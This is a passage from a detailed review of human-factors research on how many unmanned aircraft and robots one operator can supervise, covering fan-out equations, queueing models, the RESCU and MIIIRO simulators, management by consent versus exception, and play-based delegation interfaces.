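Cummings and Mitchell always gave operators four aircraft, never two, six or eight, so they didn't test whether performance fell at the limit the equation predicted. Wait times also depend on fleet size, because a single aircraft never has to queue behind another, and eight would presumably queue much more than four. A wait time measured with four aircraft therefore can't simply be put into an equation meant to find that limit. Crandall and Cummings had the same difficulty with neglect time, which changed with the size of the robot team.

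MAUVE also ran about four times faster than real time, so the published capacities are for an unusually hurried mission. Speeding up a mission shortens the flights between targets but doesn't make people think faster. If the 120 seconds of neglect in the constructed example came from such a simulation, the real figure might be 480 seconds, and with the same interaction and waiting times the equation would give 13 vehicles instead of four. The waiting times might change, though, because real missions have long quiet periods in which attention can wander.

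"Lost situation awareness" is a less definite category than its name suggests. In their 2008 article, Cummings and Mitchell describe it as time when an aircraft needed attention and the operator was doing nothing else. In the original technical report, Mitchell and colleagues describe a looser rule, attributing a wait to lost awareness if the operator was not attending to the aircraft and didn't turn to it promptly after finishing with another. Under that rule, the category would include waits in which the operator knew about a problem and chose to leave it.

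Some overloaded operators chose to neglect aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell describe one who concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes before realising that it had stopped following the plan, and missed six targets. Both left aircraft waiting, but only the second had clearly lost track of one. Deliberate neglect may have been the better strategy, but this compares only two people.

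A separate measure of situation awareness doesn't settle the matter. Mitchell and colleagues had meant to use the answers to the commander's questions, but these disagreed with the observer's ratings, so they kept only the ratings. One of the four things the observer rated was the time aircraft spent waiting at targets because of lost awareness, so it is no surprise that the ratings agreed with the wait times. The later article on scheduling strategies gives the same statistical results but attributes them to the commander's questions.

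Participants in the study, who included several serving officers, left aircraft waiting for minutes in a half-hour session, even though they were freshly trained and competing for a $50 prize. This suggests that the original equation is too optimistic for this kind of mission, but the study doesn't establish a number to replace it. Cummings and Mitchell warn that the small sample and the choice of task limit how far the results generalise.

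### Redirecting missiles, and the 70 per cent rule

The limit can also be based on how busy the operator is. Cummings and Mitchell cite a rule that performance drops significantly when utilisation goes above 70 per cent. In the constructed example without waiting, seven vehicles would keep the operator busy all the time. Five would take utilisation to 71 per cent, so the limit would be four.

The rule's origins predate drone research. Cummings and Mitchell cite a 1978 analysis of air traffic controllers' workload and a 1983 book on models of human-machine interaction. They also cite *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2007 paper by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain that reports an experiment on the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight.

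Cummings describes the simulator and its 42 Navy participants in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*. One screen had a map of missiles and targets, with bars showing each missile's launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other had a "decision matrix" showing the status of every missile that could be redirected and its possible new targets. Participants monitored the missiles and redirected them on orders from superiors, following set rules of engagement. Questions arrived in a chat window during quiet and busy periods, and the time participants took to answer served as a measure of workload. Workload rose and performance fell as the number of missiles and the complexity of the scenarios increased.

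According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, operators could effectively manage up to 12 missiles. They expected the number to be lower for aircraft, which perform a wider variety of tasks and usually need some help with navigation. Aircraft also have to land. The figure for missiles is itself uncertain. Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, assigned 42 university students 8, 12 or 16 missiles, with or without the matrix. The matrix was useful, but the results did not confirm the earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance.

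In the Navy experiment, many participants answered every chat question before turning to an urgent missile, although their instructors had repeatedly told them that chat came last. Cummings classed people as fixated if they were still answering chat questions ten seconds after an alert to redirect a missile. Fixated participants tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.29), though she had not planned this analysis and calls it exploratory. Utilisation counts a minute spent on chat the same as a minute spent on a missile, so two people with identical figures may be serving their vehicles very differently.

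Queueing theory gives a reason to expect trouble well before an operator is busy all the time, though not at 70 per cent in particular. In the simplest textbook queue, with requests that arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is:

wait = interaction time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

With an average interaction of 20 seconds, a vehicle would wait 20 seconds at 50 per cent utilisation, 47 seconds at 70 per cent and 180 seconds at 90 per cent. The wait grows faster as utilisation rises, with no clear threshold, so the sensible limit depends on how long a vehicle can safely wait. A limit on busy time also does not address the largest source of delay in MAUVE, which is operators failing to notice problems, because an operator who hasn't noticed a problem may not be busy.

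## RESCU and RESCHU: how operators divide their attention

MAUVE's operators lost the most time to aircraft whose problems they hadn't noticed, but they always had four aircraft, so the experiment couldn't show how attention changes with fleet size. Cummings's laboratory at MIT then built two simulators that vary the fleet and log which vehicle the operator is dealing with. RESCU (Research Environment for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles) gives one person two to eight identical robots in a search-and-rescue task. RESCHU adds an H for "heterogeneous" and mixes aircraft with underwater vehicles. The researchers used the logs to build computer models of the operator and the fleet, hoping to test new designs without recruiting people for each one.

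### Fetching objects before the building explodes

In RESCU, robots fetch objects from a building with an unknown layout. The map shows six objects at first and two more each minute, 22 in all. The score is the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when the building blows up after eight minutes. For each object, the operator drags a goal marker to send a robot to it, helps the robot pick it up, and sends the robot out through one of two exits. To help with the pickup, the operator finds a named American city on a zoomable map on a second screen. This task takes about 20 seconds and stands in for interpreting a camera image.

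The robots plan their own routes and share one map of what they have explored. Operators sometimes disliked the route a robot chose and redrew it. A message appears beside a robot's button when the robot is idle, has reached an object, or is carrying one without orders to leave. A message also appears in the last minute if the robot is still inside.

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, sort measurements of such a team into three classes. Interaction efficiency covers how long the operator spends dealing with a robot and how well the robot performs during that time. Neglect efficiency covers what the robot achieves alone, including its neglect time. Attention allocation efficiency covers the operator's choice of which robot to deal with next. Its measures include how long the choice takes, how often it is right, and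 how long robots wait because the operator has lost track of them. Queueing time depends on all three, because a robot may queue behind a slow city search, behind robots that stop too often, or behind one that didn't need help.

Crandall and Cummings meant the classification to be used to predict how a team of one size would perform from measurements of a team of another size. They argue that such predictions need measures from all three classes, but the original fan-out equation includes none from the third.

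### Where performance levelled off

RESCU was the simulator in the 12-person maze experiment that found the same switching time for every team size. Most participants were students, and each ran six sessions, one with each team size (two, four, six and eight robots) and then repeats of their first two. Teams of two robots collected just under eight objects. The count rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off about three objects higher. This understates the gain, because every object counted the same and larger teams fetched more objects from deep inside the building.

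Operators with six or eight robots also left significantly more of them inside than operators with two or four. Some misjudged the robots' speed or the time a city search would take, and others used too many robots near the end. These losses count against the larger teams, so the best team size of four to six depends partly on how lost robots are scored. If a robot were worth five objects, a smaller team would probably be better.

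In their first paper on this experiment, Crandall and Cummings give the average times below, in seconds. Each robot cycles through interaction, neglect and waiting, so the share of time the operator is busy is roughly the number of robots × interaction time / cycle length. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

| Robots | Interaction | Neglect | Waiting | Operator busy | Fan-out, counting waits |
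|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 74% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 84% | 1.8 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 90% | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 93% | 1.6 |

By this estimate, two robots already kept the operator busier than the 70 per cent rule allows, yet people did better with four. Much of the work with two robots was optional. Operators with time to spare changed goals and routes whenever a robot seemed to behave oddly, but with larger teams they mostly left the robots alone. A busy operator may therefore have plenty of capacity left.

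The fan-out column uses the equation from the MAUVE experiment, which adds waiting time to interaction time. Unlike the original equation, it gives nearly the same estimate for every team size, but that estimate is less than half the number of robots that people managed well. Crandall and Cummings tried two other methods. Counting active robots, as Olsen and Wood did, gave about four from the eight-robot sessions and fewer from the smaller teams. The neglect-tolerance model of 2005 gave five from the six-robot sessions and three from all the others. None of the methods gave a limit between four and six for every team size.

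Crandall and Cummings also estimated how often operators chose the right robot. They simulated various rules for choosing, took the most successful one as the standard, and compared people's choices with it. Agreement fell as the number of robots grew. Some of that fall would happen even if operators' judgment stayed equally good, because a person picking at random would be right half the time with two robots and less often with eight.

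### Predicting a design that nobody has tried

Averages such as those in the table hide a lot of variation. In 2009, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, replaced them with recorded behaviour. Their raw material is a log that lists, at each time step, the state of each robot and which robot, if any, the operator is dealing with. They distinguish 22 states, according to such things as whether a robot is carrying an object and whether it knows the way to its goal. The model then works as follows:

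1. The researchers cut the log into four kinds of sample: what a robot did during an interaction, what it did while the operator ignored it, how long the operator took to start the next interaction, and what state the chosen robot was in.
2. The program starts an imaginary mission and draws one of the recorded delays. All the robots carry on with what they were doing until the delay is over.
3. It draws a choice of robot from the choices that operators made in similar situations.
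4. It draws a recorded interaction that began in the same state and plays it back for that robot, followed by a recorded stretch of neglect.
5. It returns to step 2 until the eight minutes are up. The prediction is the average of 5,000 such missions.

The draws are weighted towards samples from about the same point in the mission, because people behave differently when the building is about to explode. A sample recorded 10 seconds earlier or later gets 61 per cent of the weight of one from the same second, and one 30 seconds away gets about 1 per cent.

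To predict the effect of a new design, the researchers edit the samples. One design was an image aid that marked two possible cities on the map and was right 70 to 75 per cent of the time. In a separate trial, the aid shortened searches by about five seconds, so the researchers shortened the recorded searches by the same amount. In the other design, an idle robot picked its own goal and set off after 15 seconds unless the operator overruled it, a form of management by exception. Where a recorded robot had waited outside for longer than that, the researchers cut the recording at 15 seconds and spliced in one of a robot that had just received a goal.

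Crandall and colleagues tested the predictions on 64 people in four groups of 16, who had the image aid, the self-chosen goals, both, or neither. The model used data only from the group with neither, and the researchers scaled its predictions to correct for its known errors with that group. Of the 24 predictions, which covered objects collected and robots lost for three designs and four team sizes, 22 fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval around the observed average. In one of the two misses, the model predicted that self-chosen goals would reduce losses in two-robot teams, but losses rose slightly. The researchers suggest that operators may have put too much trust in the robots' ability to get out by themselves, which the model could not represent.

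The tests of these forecasts were weak because, with 16 people per group, the confidence intervals were wide. Only the two aids together led people to collect statistically significantly more objects than the unaided group, so a forecast of no change would probably have passed many of the same tests.

The model is more useful for comparing designs. These are its predictions of how much each would raise the score:

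| Design | 2 robots | 4 robots | 6 robots | 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image aid | 15% | 21% | 16% | 26% |
| Self-chosen goals | 4% | 10% | 18% | 23% |
| Both | 16% | 33% | 41% | 59% |
| Both, with each lost robot costing double | 9% | 24% | 27% | 36% |

Letting robots choose their own goals helps little when there are only two, because they seldom wait long for orders. With eight robots, it helps nearly as much as the image aid. A designer who tested this feature only on a small team might well drop it.

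### Telling operators which robot to choose

If the model can predict the effect of a new aid, it might also predict the effect of choosing robots differently. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, began with the 16 people who had worked without aids. Given eight robots, these operators sent more than six into the building in the first minute, on average. In the last minute they hurried robots back out, often without having achieved anything by sending them in. Only three of the 16 left their surplus robots unused, although any of them could have done so and scored about as well as with six robots.

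To compute a better allocation, the researchers merged the 22 states into five: a robot could need a goal, be ready to pick something up, be idle inside the building, need a better route, or be doing fine. Robots that were doing fine always had the lowest priority, which leaves 24 ways to order the other four states. Allowing a different order in each of the eight minutes gives 24⁸ schedules, or about 110 billion. They searched these with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from each round and makes new ones by mixing and altering them.

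Much of the winning schedule made sense. It gave low priority to sending robots in during the last three minutes. From the second minute to the fifth it favoured jobs the robots couldn't do for themselves over improving their routes, and in the sixth it put routes first. But it also put routes first in the opening minute, when most robots hadn't set off, and the researchers could not see why that would help. The model predicted that operators with eight robots who followed the schedule would collect at least one more object, lose less than half as many robots, and score nearly three more points.

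Twelve new people tried this with eight robots, in three versions of the display. In the manual version, they chose robots freely. In the guided version, the software highlighted the robots the schedule recommended. In the automatic version, they pressed a "Next" button to get a recommended robot, which they could reject by unticking a box.

| Version | Choices that matched the schedule |
|---|---|
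| Random choice | 30% |
| Manual | about 50% |
| Guided | about 60% |
| Automatic | over 95% |

Scores did not differ significantly between the three versions, and the automatic one had the lowest average. People departed from the supposedly best schedule in half their choices and did at least as well as when they followed it, so the 50 per cent figure does not mean that they chose the wrong robot half the time.

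The prediction failed for two reasons. A computer upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average city search from 20 seconds to 15. After the researchers corrected for this, the model still predicted too many objects, because interactions in the automatic version took 1.6 seconds longer than in the earlier experiment. Operators who hadn't chosen a robot themselves sometimes had to work out what it was doing before they could help it. The model's predictions matched the results once the researchers entered the longer interactions, but by then they were using measurements from the sessions they were trying to predict.

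People found the automatic version less demanding, but eight of the 12 liked it least, many because they couldn't go to the robot they wanted. Eight liked the guided version best. Several said it had drawn their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed, even though they often ignored its advice. *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* describes a similar contrast in an earlier experiment. Showing operators the robots' requests for help improved performance, but an aid that showed one request at a time, in order of arrival, did worse. Both results favour displays that point out neglected robots and leave the choice to the operator.

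In the project's final report, Crandall and Cummings (2008) suggest that the model could also be used to find where operators need help. The computed schedule improved on operators' results much more in getting robots out than in collecting objects. A designer who could afford only one new feature might therefore choose one that helps operators in the last two minutes of the mission.

The method can be used in other simulators, since any fleet has interactions, periods of neglect and choices to record. But the numbers need to be measured again, even after small changes to the same task. Average neglect time more than doubled when the number of robots rose from two to eight, and a mouse wheel shortened the city search by a quarter. In further simulations by Crandall and colleagues, the schedule remained the best available when operators took half or twice as long to choose a robot, but not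 when they searched the city much faster or slower than average.

### One operator as a queue

RESCHU adds a further problem because its vehicles differ. Nehme, Mekdeci and colleagues (2008) note in *The Impact of Heterogeneity on Operator Performance in Future Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that earlier studies had generally used identical vehicles. An underwater vehicle reaches its targets less often than an aircraft, and some targets may take more camera work than others, so a single average for neglect time and another for interaction time no longer describe the team.

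Nehme therefore modelled the operator as the only server in a queue, like the only cashier in a shop. Events join the queue when a vehicle reaches its target, when something changes in the surroundings, or when the operator decides to improve a plan that was already working. Each type of event has its own arrival rate and range of service times. Another rule determines which event the operator handles first.

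Suppose four events arrive within 100 seconds, and the operator handles them in order of arrival. The table gives the waits in seconds, first for an operator who notices each event at once and then for one who, once free, needs five seconds to notice the next.

| Event | Arrives at | Work needed | Wait if noticed at once | Wait with 5 s to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 1 reaches its target | 0 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
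| A threat appears ahead of aircraft 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| The underwater vehicle reaches its target | 15 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| A threat appears ahead of aircraft 3 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | 70 | 25 | 65 |

Both operators do 70 seconds of work, so both have a utilisation of 70 per cent. The slower one spends only 20 seconds noticing events, but the vehicles wait 40 seconds longer in total because each delay also holds up the events behind it. The order in which an operator handles events also affects the wait. If the first operator deals with the underwater vehicle before aircraft 2, the total wait rises from 25 seconds to 45, and aircraft 2 flies towards the threat for 40 seconds before the operator turns it.

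In Nehme's simulation, the delay from poor awareness has a U-shaped relationship with utilisation. It is shortest at moderate utilisation and lengthens when the operator has too much to do, or so little that attention wanders. This resembles Robert Yerkes and John Dodson's 1908 report that mice learned a difficult task fastest when the electric shocks for mistakes were of medium strength.

The low end of the curve is harder to establish because Nehme's measure of utilisation excludes monitoring, so it can't be used to tell a daydreaming operator from a watchful one. Short online sessions also give people little time to get bored, a problem that the longer OPS-USERS experiments address.

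Nehme checked the simulation by comparing it with the data it was based on, using it to predict other conditions, pushing its inputs to extremes, and applying it to data from an older experiment. He then used it to look for better designs, and the results indicated that some changes could cut the average vehicle's waiting time by 30 per cent. He made some of the recommended changes, and further experiments confirmed the predicted benefit.

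The simulation also indicated that waits get longer when service times differ by more than 40 per cent. According to queueing theory, this happens because an occasional very long job delays everything that arrives behind it. In the textbook queue from the discussion of MAUVE, with random service times averaging 20 seconds and an operator who is busy 70 per cent of the time, the average wait is 47 seconds. If every job takes exactly 20 seconds, the average wait drops to 23 seconds, even though the operator does the same amount of work. For a mixed fleet, shortening the longest camera searches may therefore help more than taking a second or two off every task.

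Donmez, Nehme and Cummings tested the link between utilisation and awareness separately in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2010). They measured how the waits caused by poor attention varied with utilisation, and built that relationship into the simulation. The simulation then reproduced their data more accurately and made better predictions for teams with a different mix of vehicles. This is good evidence that a simulation should let attention vary with workload, but weaker evidence for the full U shape, because a curve that only rose with utilisation might also have improved the fit.

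RESCHU SP, the later Navy version, needs more than one queue. According to Mobility Engineering, the operator defends an oil platform using surface vessels, which alone can identify unknown contacts, and underwater vehicles, which alone can attack enemies. When the operator identifies a contact as hostile, this creates a new job of assigning an underwater vehicle to it. Jobs pass between the operator, the software and the vehicles, and sometimes return to one that has already handled them. Faster identification might therefore only lengthen the queue for attacks.

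### Predicting a miss from the operator's gaze

Queueing models predict how long vehicles will wait on average, so they can't identify when an operator is about to overlook one. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory tried to predict these mistakes from where the operator was looking. Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton (2010), in *Single operator, multiple robots*, based a model of the operator's situation awareness on eye movements. Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Operator Overload*, turned the approach into a warning system.

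The task had hazard areas that damaged any aircraft flying through them. The model started from the time limits in the fan-out equations, but recalculated them moment by moment and added the operator's eye fixations. Suppose two aircraft are both 20 seconds from a hazard and each would take 8 seconds to reroute. An ordinary proximity alarm would sound for both. But if the operator has just looked at the first and has not looked at the second for a minute, a warning about the second is more useful.

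Breslow and colleagues ran the model while people worked, and alerted them whenever it predicted that they would fail to prevent damage. The damage rate was half that of a condition without alerts. This result depends on both the model's accuracy and the operators' responses, so it doesn't show how many failures the model missed or how many alerts were unnecessary. It also doesn't prove that the eye tracker was worth its cost, because a plain proximity alarm might have prevented as much damage, though with more interruptions.

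Gaze data is also of little use without information about the vehicles, because an operator can safely look away from an aircraft in open sky for minutes. *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, by Lim, Choi and colleagues, describes an experimental ground station that therefore combines real-time gaze data with the state of each aircraft and the mission.

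Breslow and colleagues found that their model generalised well to variants of the original task. It did better than the RESCU model did after a change of mouse wheel, but variants of one task are still much alike. Any supervisor of several vehicles has limited time to act and can look at only one place at once, so the same two factors should be useful in modelling other tasks. How long a vehicle can safely go without a glance would need measuring again for each new display, especially one where the operator can follow several aircraft with peripheral vision.

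## MIIIRO, ALOA and RoboFlag: how much to leave to the automation

Letting vehicles act on their own is one way to keep them from waiting for their operator. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and their partners spent more than a decade testing how much autonomy to allow. Several of their experiments compare management by consent, in which the automation acts only if the operator approves, with management by exception, in which it acts unless the operator vetoes the action.

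Consent and exception differ mainly in what happens when the operator is busy. If the planner suggests a new route around a missile site and the operator doesn't respond, an aircraft under consent keeps to its old route and flies into the site. Under exception it takes the new route, which is better unless the planner has made a mistake. The choice therefore depends on how often the planner is wrong and how often the operator is too busy to answer. In MAUVE, operators scored best when the computer fired by itself, which favours exception, but the Air Force results are less favourable to it.

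### Consent, exception and manual control

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had 12 people search for targets with one, two and four simulated aircraft. Each person tried manual control, management by consent and management by exception. The decision aid was always right for half the group and right 95 per cent of the time for the other half. The researchers didn't tell people how accurate their aid was.

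Performance was clearly better under consent than under manual control or exception. The effect of the automation level on ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust depended on the number of aircraft and the accuracy of the aid. Only about six people worked with an aid that erred once in 20 suggestions, and it gave them few errors to catch. The experiment is therefore better evidence about consent and exception, which everyone tried, than about how accurate an aid has to be.

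The laboratory's next testbed was MIIIRO. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues describe two experiments with it in *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*, the proceedings edited by Vincenzi (2004). In the first experiment, 16 people supervised two aircraft in some sessions and four in others. A 16-minute session with four aircraft included 66 pictures, 16 suggested changes of route and two unidentified aircraft. Software drew red boxes around the suspected targets in each picture. The operator corrected the boxes and then accepted or rejected the picture. Under exception, the computer processed a picture by itself after 40 seconds and adopted a new route after 15 seconds. For one group, the software was right about 98 per cent of the time for pictures and always right for routes, while for the other group it was right 75 per cent of the time for both.

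The level of automation made little difference because people hardly ever let the automation act. At both levels, they dealt with a picture in 12 seconds on average, long before the 40 seconds ran out, so management by exception became management by consent in practice.

The second experiment used four aircraft throughout and, in half the sessions, cut the limits to 15 seconds for pictures and 10 for routes. The computer then processed 12.4 per cent of the pictures, compared with 1 per cent under the longer limits. Operators still did most of the work by hand. Under management by exception, they rated the sessions with short limits as harder and more demanding, although this mode was supposed to reduce workload. The researchers suspected that people hurried to respond before the computer could carry out a wrong decision. They also thought people might rely more on the automation in longer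 sessions, as their attention flagged.

### More aircraft, and a second operator

Accounts of MIIIRO differ on whether four aircraft are harder to supervise than two. Nelson and colleagues cite an unpublished 2003 manuscript from the laboratory as showing no significant difference, except in combination with other variables. In the experiment published in 2004, though, people with four aircraft were significantly slower at the picture, route and warning-light tasks, and their aircraft spent more time in threat areas. They also rated four aircraft as more work and trusted the system less. It isn't clear whether the two accounts describe the same sessions, but the published one is the better guide because it reports its tests.

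Nelson and colleagues' own comparison of three and five aircraft, with 24 cadets, supports the same conclusion. The tasks are in the order of priority the cadets had learned.

| Task | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to an unidentified aircraft | 8.5 s | 11.9 s |
| Accept or reject a new route | 6.1 s | 7.7 s |
| Mark enemy tanks in pictures | 92% correct | 92% correct |
| Respond to the warning light | 91% correct | 71% correct |

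All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for tanks. The cadets sensibly gave the warning light less attention and kept up with the pictures, because the light mattered less. But the unidentified aircraft had the highest priority, and their response to it slowed by 40 per cent. Responding took only a click and a typed code word, so most of the extra time probably went by before the cadets noticed the new symbol. Workload on the modified Cooper-Harper scale rose from 4.2 to 7.0.

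The National Aerospace Laboratory of the Netherlands tested automatic fault detection that left the decisions to people. It built a simulator called MUST (Multi-UA Supervision Testbed), in which one operator watches the routes and instruments while a second works the cameras. Eight pairs of students carried out missions with one to four aircraft. Each aircraft had its own target to find and developed one fault. In half the sessions, a red bar showed which aircraft had the fault a few seconds after it began. In the rest, the first operator had to find the fault by switching between aircraft and reading their instruments.

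That operator's workload rose with the number of aircraft, though the increase only just reached significance. The warning did not significantly reduce workload. Situation awareness ratings didn't change either. The pairs found every target, reported every fault correctly and kept out of every threat area. Because all the scores were perfect, the experiment can't show whether the warning improved performance, or at what number of aircraft performance would have begun to fall. The faults were also easy to deal with, since each one corrected itself once the operator had reported its type and pressed a button. A real fault would have left the operator with an aircraft to bring home. Two people looked after MUST's four aircraft, which is the same ratio as one MIIIRO operator with two.

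### Setting the level task by task

MIIIRO used one level of automation for both pictures and routes. ALOA sets the level for each task separately, so researchers can test whether the level chosen for one task affects another. Ruff and Calhoun summarise a series of experiments on two linked tasks. Whenever new pictures were needed, the operator first allocated them to aircraft and then rerouted the aircraft to suit. At the low level, the operator made most of the selections for a task, and at the high level the software carried out many of the steps.

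Operators completed both tasks faster when the automation levels matched, whether both low or both high, than when one was high and the other low. Extra automation can't explain this, because each task was highly automated equally often in the matched and mixed sessions. The levels of these two tasks also affected performance on the image analysis task, which came up more often than any other. Operators reported a fairly low workload, so the researchers repeated the experiment with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Operators again performed better on several tasks when the levels matched.

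Ruff and Calhoun attribute the advantage to mode errors, in which a person acts on a false belief about how the automation is set. An operator who has just watched the software allocate the pictures may do nothing, expecting it to finish the routes too, when it is waiting for the operator's selection. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that changing from one way of working to another takes effort even if the operator knows exactly which level of automation applies.

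In either case, a designer can't choose the best level of automation for each task separately and then combine the tasks. It also isn't obvious when the levels of two tasks match. Ruff and Calhoun ask whether software that offers alternative allocations is at the same level as software that offers alternative routes, and they have no answer.

The best level of automation may also depend on the person. In an ALOA experiment with 12 people, those with high scores on a personality scale for emotion were more accurate at the routing task at both levels, but at the allocation task only at the high level. The researchers compared five traits with many measures of performance, so some of these relationships could easily be due to chance. A stronger result came from an experiment in which people could set the level for image analysis themselves. Highly extraverted people chose the setting in which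 the automation acted unless they vetoed it, and less extraverted people chose the one in which it waited for their consent.

### Automation that changes with the operator

A fixed level of automation has to suit both busy and quiet periods. Adaptive automation changes the level, usually by taking over more when the operator is struggling. In ALOA, the software tracked performance on five kinds of task. It raised the level for image analysis when performance dropped and lowered it when performance recovered. People did better on image analysis and on other tasks than they did with a constant level, and they preferred the adaptive automation. But the level went up more often than it came down, which tended to leave people at the high settings where complacency is most likely. When the researchers made it easier for the level to come down, image analysis was still faster and more accurate than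 with a constant level.

A further experiment, with 24 people, raised doubts about why this works. The level of automation followed performance as before in one group, and changed at set times regardless of performance in another. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, so perhaps the changes themselves had kept people alert and their timing mattered little. However, the level changed significantly more often in the group where it followed performance, which makes the groups harder to compare. Ruff and Calhoun recommend pairing people so that both get the same changes but only one person's performance triggers them.

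Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) had people supervise simulated air and ground vehicles with different amounts of help from a program that recognised targets. In the adaptive version, the software tracked how well each person spotted changes on a map and switched the program on only if they missed too many. The program was always on in a second version and always off in a third. Both automated versions improved change detection and situation awareness and reduced workload compared with manual work. The adaptive version also led to better change detection and lower workload than constant automation. This is good evidence that help at the right moment can be better than constant help, but it leaves open whether the same amount of help at random moments would have worked as well.

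Wilson and Russell, in a paper in Vincenzi's proceedings, did include random help. Five people supervised four aircraft on a bombing mission and had to mark six targets in the radar pictures from each. Sensors recorded their brain activity, heart rate and blinking, and a neural network trained on each person's data estimated every second whether that person was overloaded. If so, the simulation slowed down the aircraft whose pictures the person was examining. In the difficult sessions, people marked an average of 5.2 targets correctly with this help, 3.8 without it, and 3.9 when the aircraft slowed at random for the same total time. Timing therefore mattered a great deal here, even though the network was right only a little over 70 per cent of the time. But five people is a very small sample, and outside a simulator this kind of help would add danger, because an aircraft that slows down over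 defended territory spends longer within range of the defences.

Operators can also change the level of automation themselves, which researchers call adaptable automation. In the ALOA experiment that compared it with adaptive automation, people who controlled the level were slightly better at spotting changes on the display but took slightly longer over the pictures. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that having to choose a level kept people involved but gave them some extra work.

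### Calling a play

In delegation, the operator gives the automation a job and decides how much detail to specify, whereas consent and exception both start with the machine's suggestion. Christopher Miller and colleagues at the company Smart Information Flow Technologies developed a delegation interface called Playbook. The name comes from American football, in which a quarterback calls a complicated manoeuvre by a short name and the players work out their own parts. In Playbook, a play is a named group behaviour that the operator can call unchanged or adjust.

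Miller, Funk and colleagues explain the idea in Vincenzi's volume with a play called Overwatch, which provides continuous pictures of a place. A platoon commander on foot, with no time to manage aircraft, calls the play and marks a street junction on a map. The software then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It expands the play into its parts, such as launching an aircraft, flying to the junction and scanning it.
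2. It looks for aircraft that can do the job. At night, for example, it rules out those without night cameras.
3. If no aircraft is suitable, it tells the commander, who can revise the play. Otherwise it plans the flight and starts it.
4. It monitors the flight and revises the plan when necessary.

The commander can also specify the aircraft or the start and end times, and the software plans around whatever the commander has fixed. To do this well, a supervisor must know what the software can't do and give it fuller instructions there, as a manager would with a new employee. When Miller and colleagues wrote, their software could command only single flights, but they planned to have it coordinate three different aircraft from one 15-second instruction.

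Plays are especially useful when vehicles have to act together. *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR* points out that an operator who controls robots one at a time has to plan and predict several actions for every joint manoeuvre, and can easily get the timing wrong. The fan-out equation does not account for this difficulty because it assumes that the robots are independent.

Most of the early evidence on plays comes from RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. The operator commands a team of robots against a computer-controlled team and can see an opposing robot only when one of their own is close enough to detect it. In an experiment that Squire, Galster and Parasuraman report in Vincenzi's volume, nine people played 45 games each. In some games they could only direct robots to points on the field, in others they could only call plays, and in the rest they could do both.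 The three available plays were circling in attack, circling in defence and patrolling the border. The players rated their situation awareness from 0 to 100.

| Control | Average length of game | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 54.1 s | 82.0 |
| Plays only | 69.7 s | 70.6 |
| Both | 50.8 s | 70.8 |

The type of control made no significant difference to how many games people won. Games ended sooner when people had both manual control and plays than when they had plays alone. They were also slightly shorter than with manual control alone, but that difference was not significant. The averages include lost games, so a shorter game isn't always a better one. People rated their workload highest when they had both types of control, probably because they had to keep deciding which to use. In this experiment, flexibility was useful mainly because people could step in when a play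 was going badly. The experiment offered only three plays, so it shows little about what a larger playbook could do.

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three RoboFlag experiments with up to eight robots. In the first, the delegation interface led to more wins and shorter games when people couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, people performed best when they had both plays and manual control, though their workload rose slightly. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in whether people could give orders to single robots or groups and in how general the orders could be. Flexible interfaces did better with four robots but not with eight, probably because choosing how to give an order takes effort and the operator has less time for it with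 eight robots. This weakens the case for delegation, since operators need the most help with larger teams.

The Air Force laboratory later developed FLEX-IT, in which an operator can move between a control stick, intermediate commands and spoken plays. Nineteen operators of uninhabited aircraft saw a demonstration and thought the approach promising, though their opinions can't show that it would improve performance. One intermediate command, the noodle, is a bendable line extending from the front of an aircraft on the map. The operator shapes it into the path the aircraft should fly next, typically in less than a minute. The researchers estimated from hypothetical flight times that this takes 90 per cent less attention than flying the path by hand. IMPACT, a later system from the laboratory and its partners, applies plays to a mixed fleet of air, ground and surface vehicles that defends a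 military base. The operator chooses a play and a place, and the software proposes which vehicles to send and how. Other researchers have since used plays to command about 100 robots.

### Time saved and readiness lost

The case for more automation is that it frees the operator's time. In MIIIRO, 66 pictures at 12 seconds each took up about 13 minutes of a 16-minute session, assuming that operators did nothing else while a picture was open. The software had already marked the suspected targets, so operators spent most of that time checking its work. If its accuracy figures apply to whole pictures, the more accurate version would have got one or two of the 66 wrong without any checking, and the less accurate version 16 or 17. Checking every picture was therefore a reasonable use of time only with the less accurate version.

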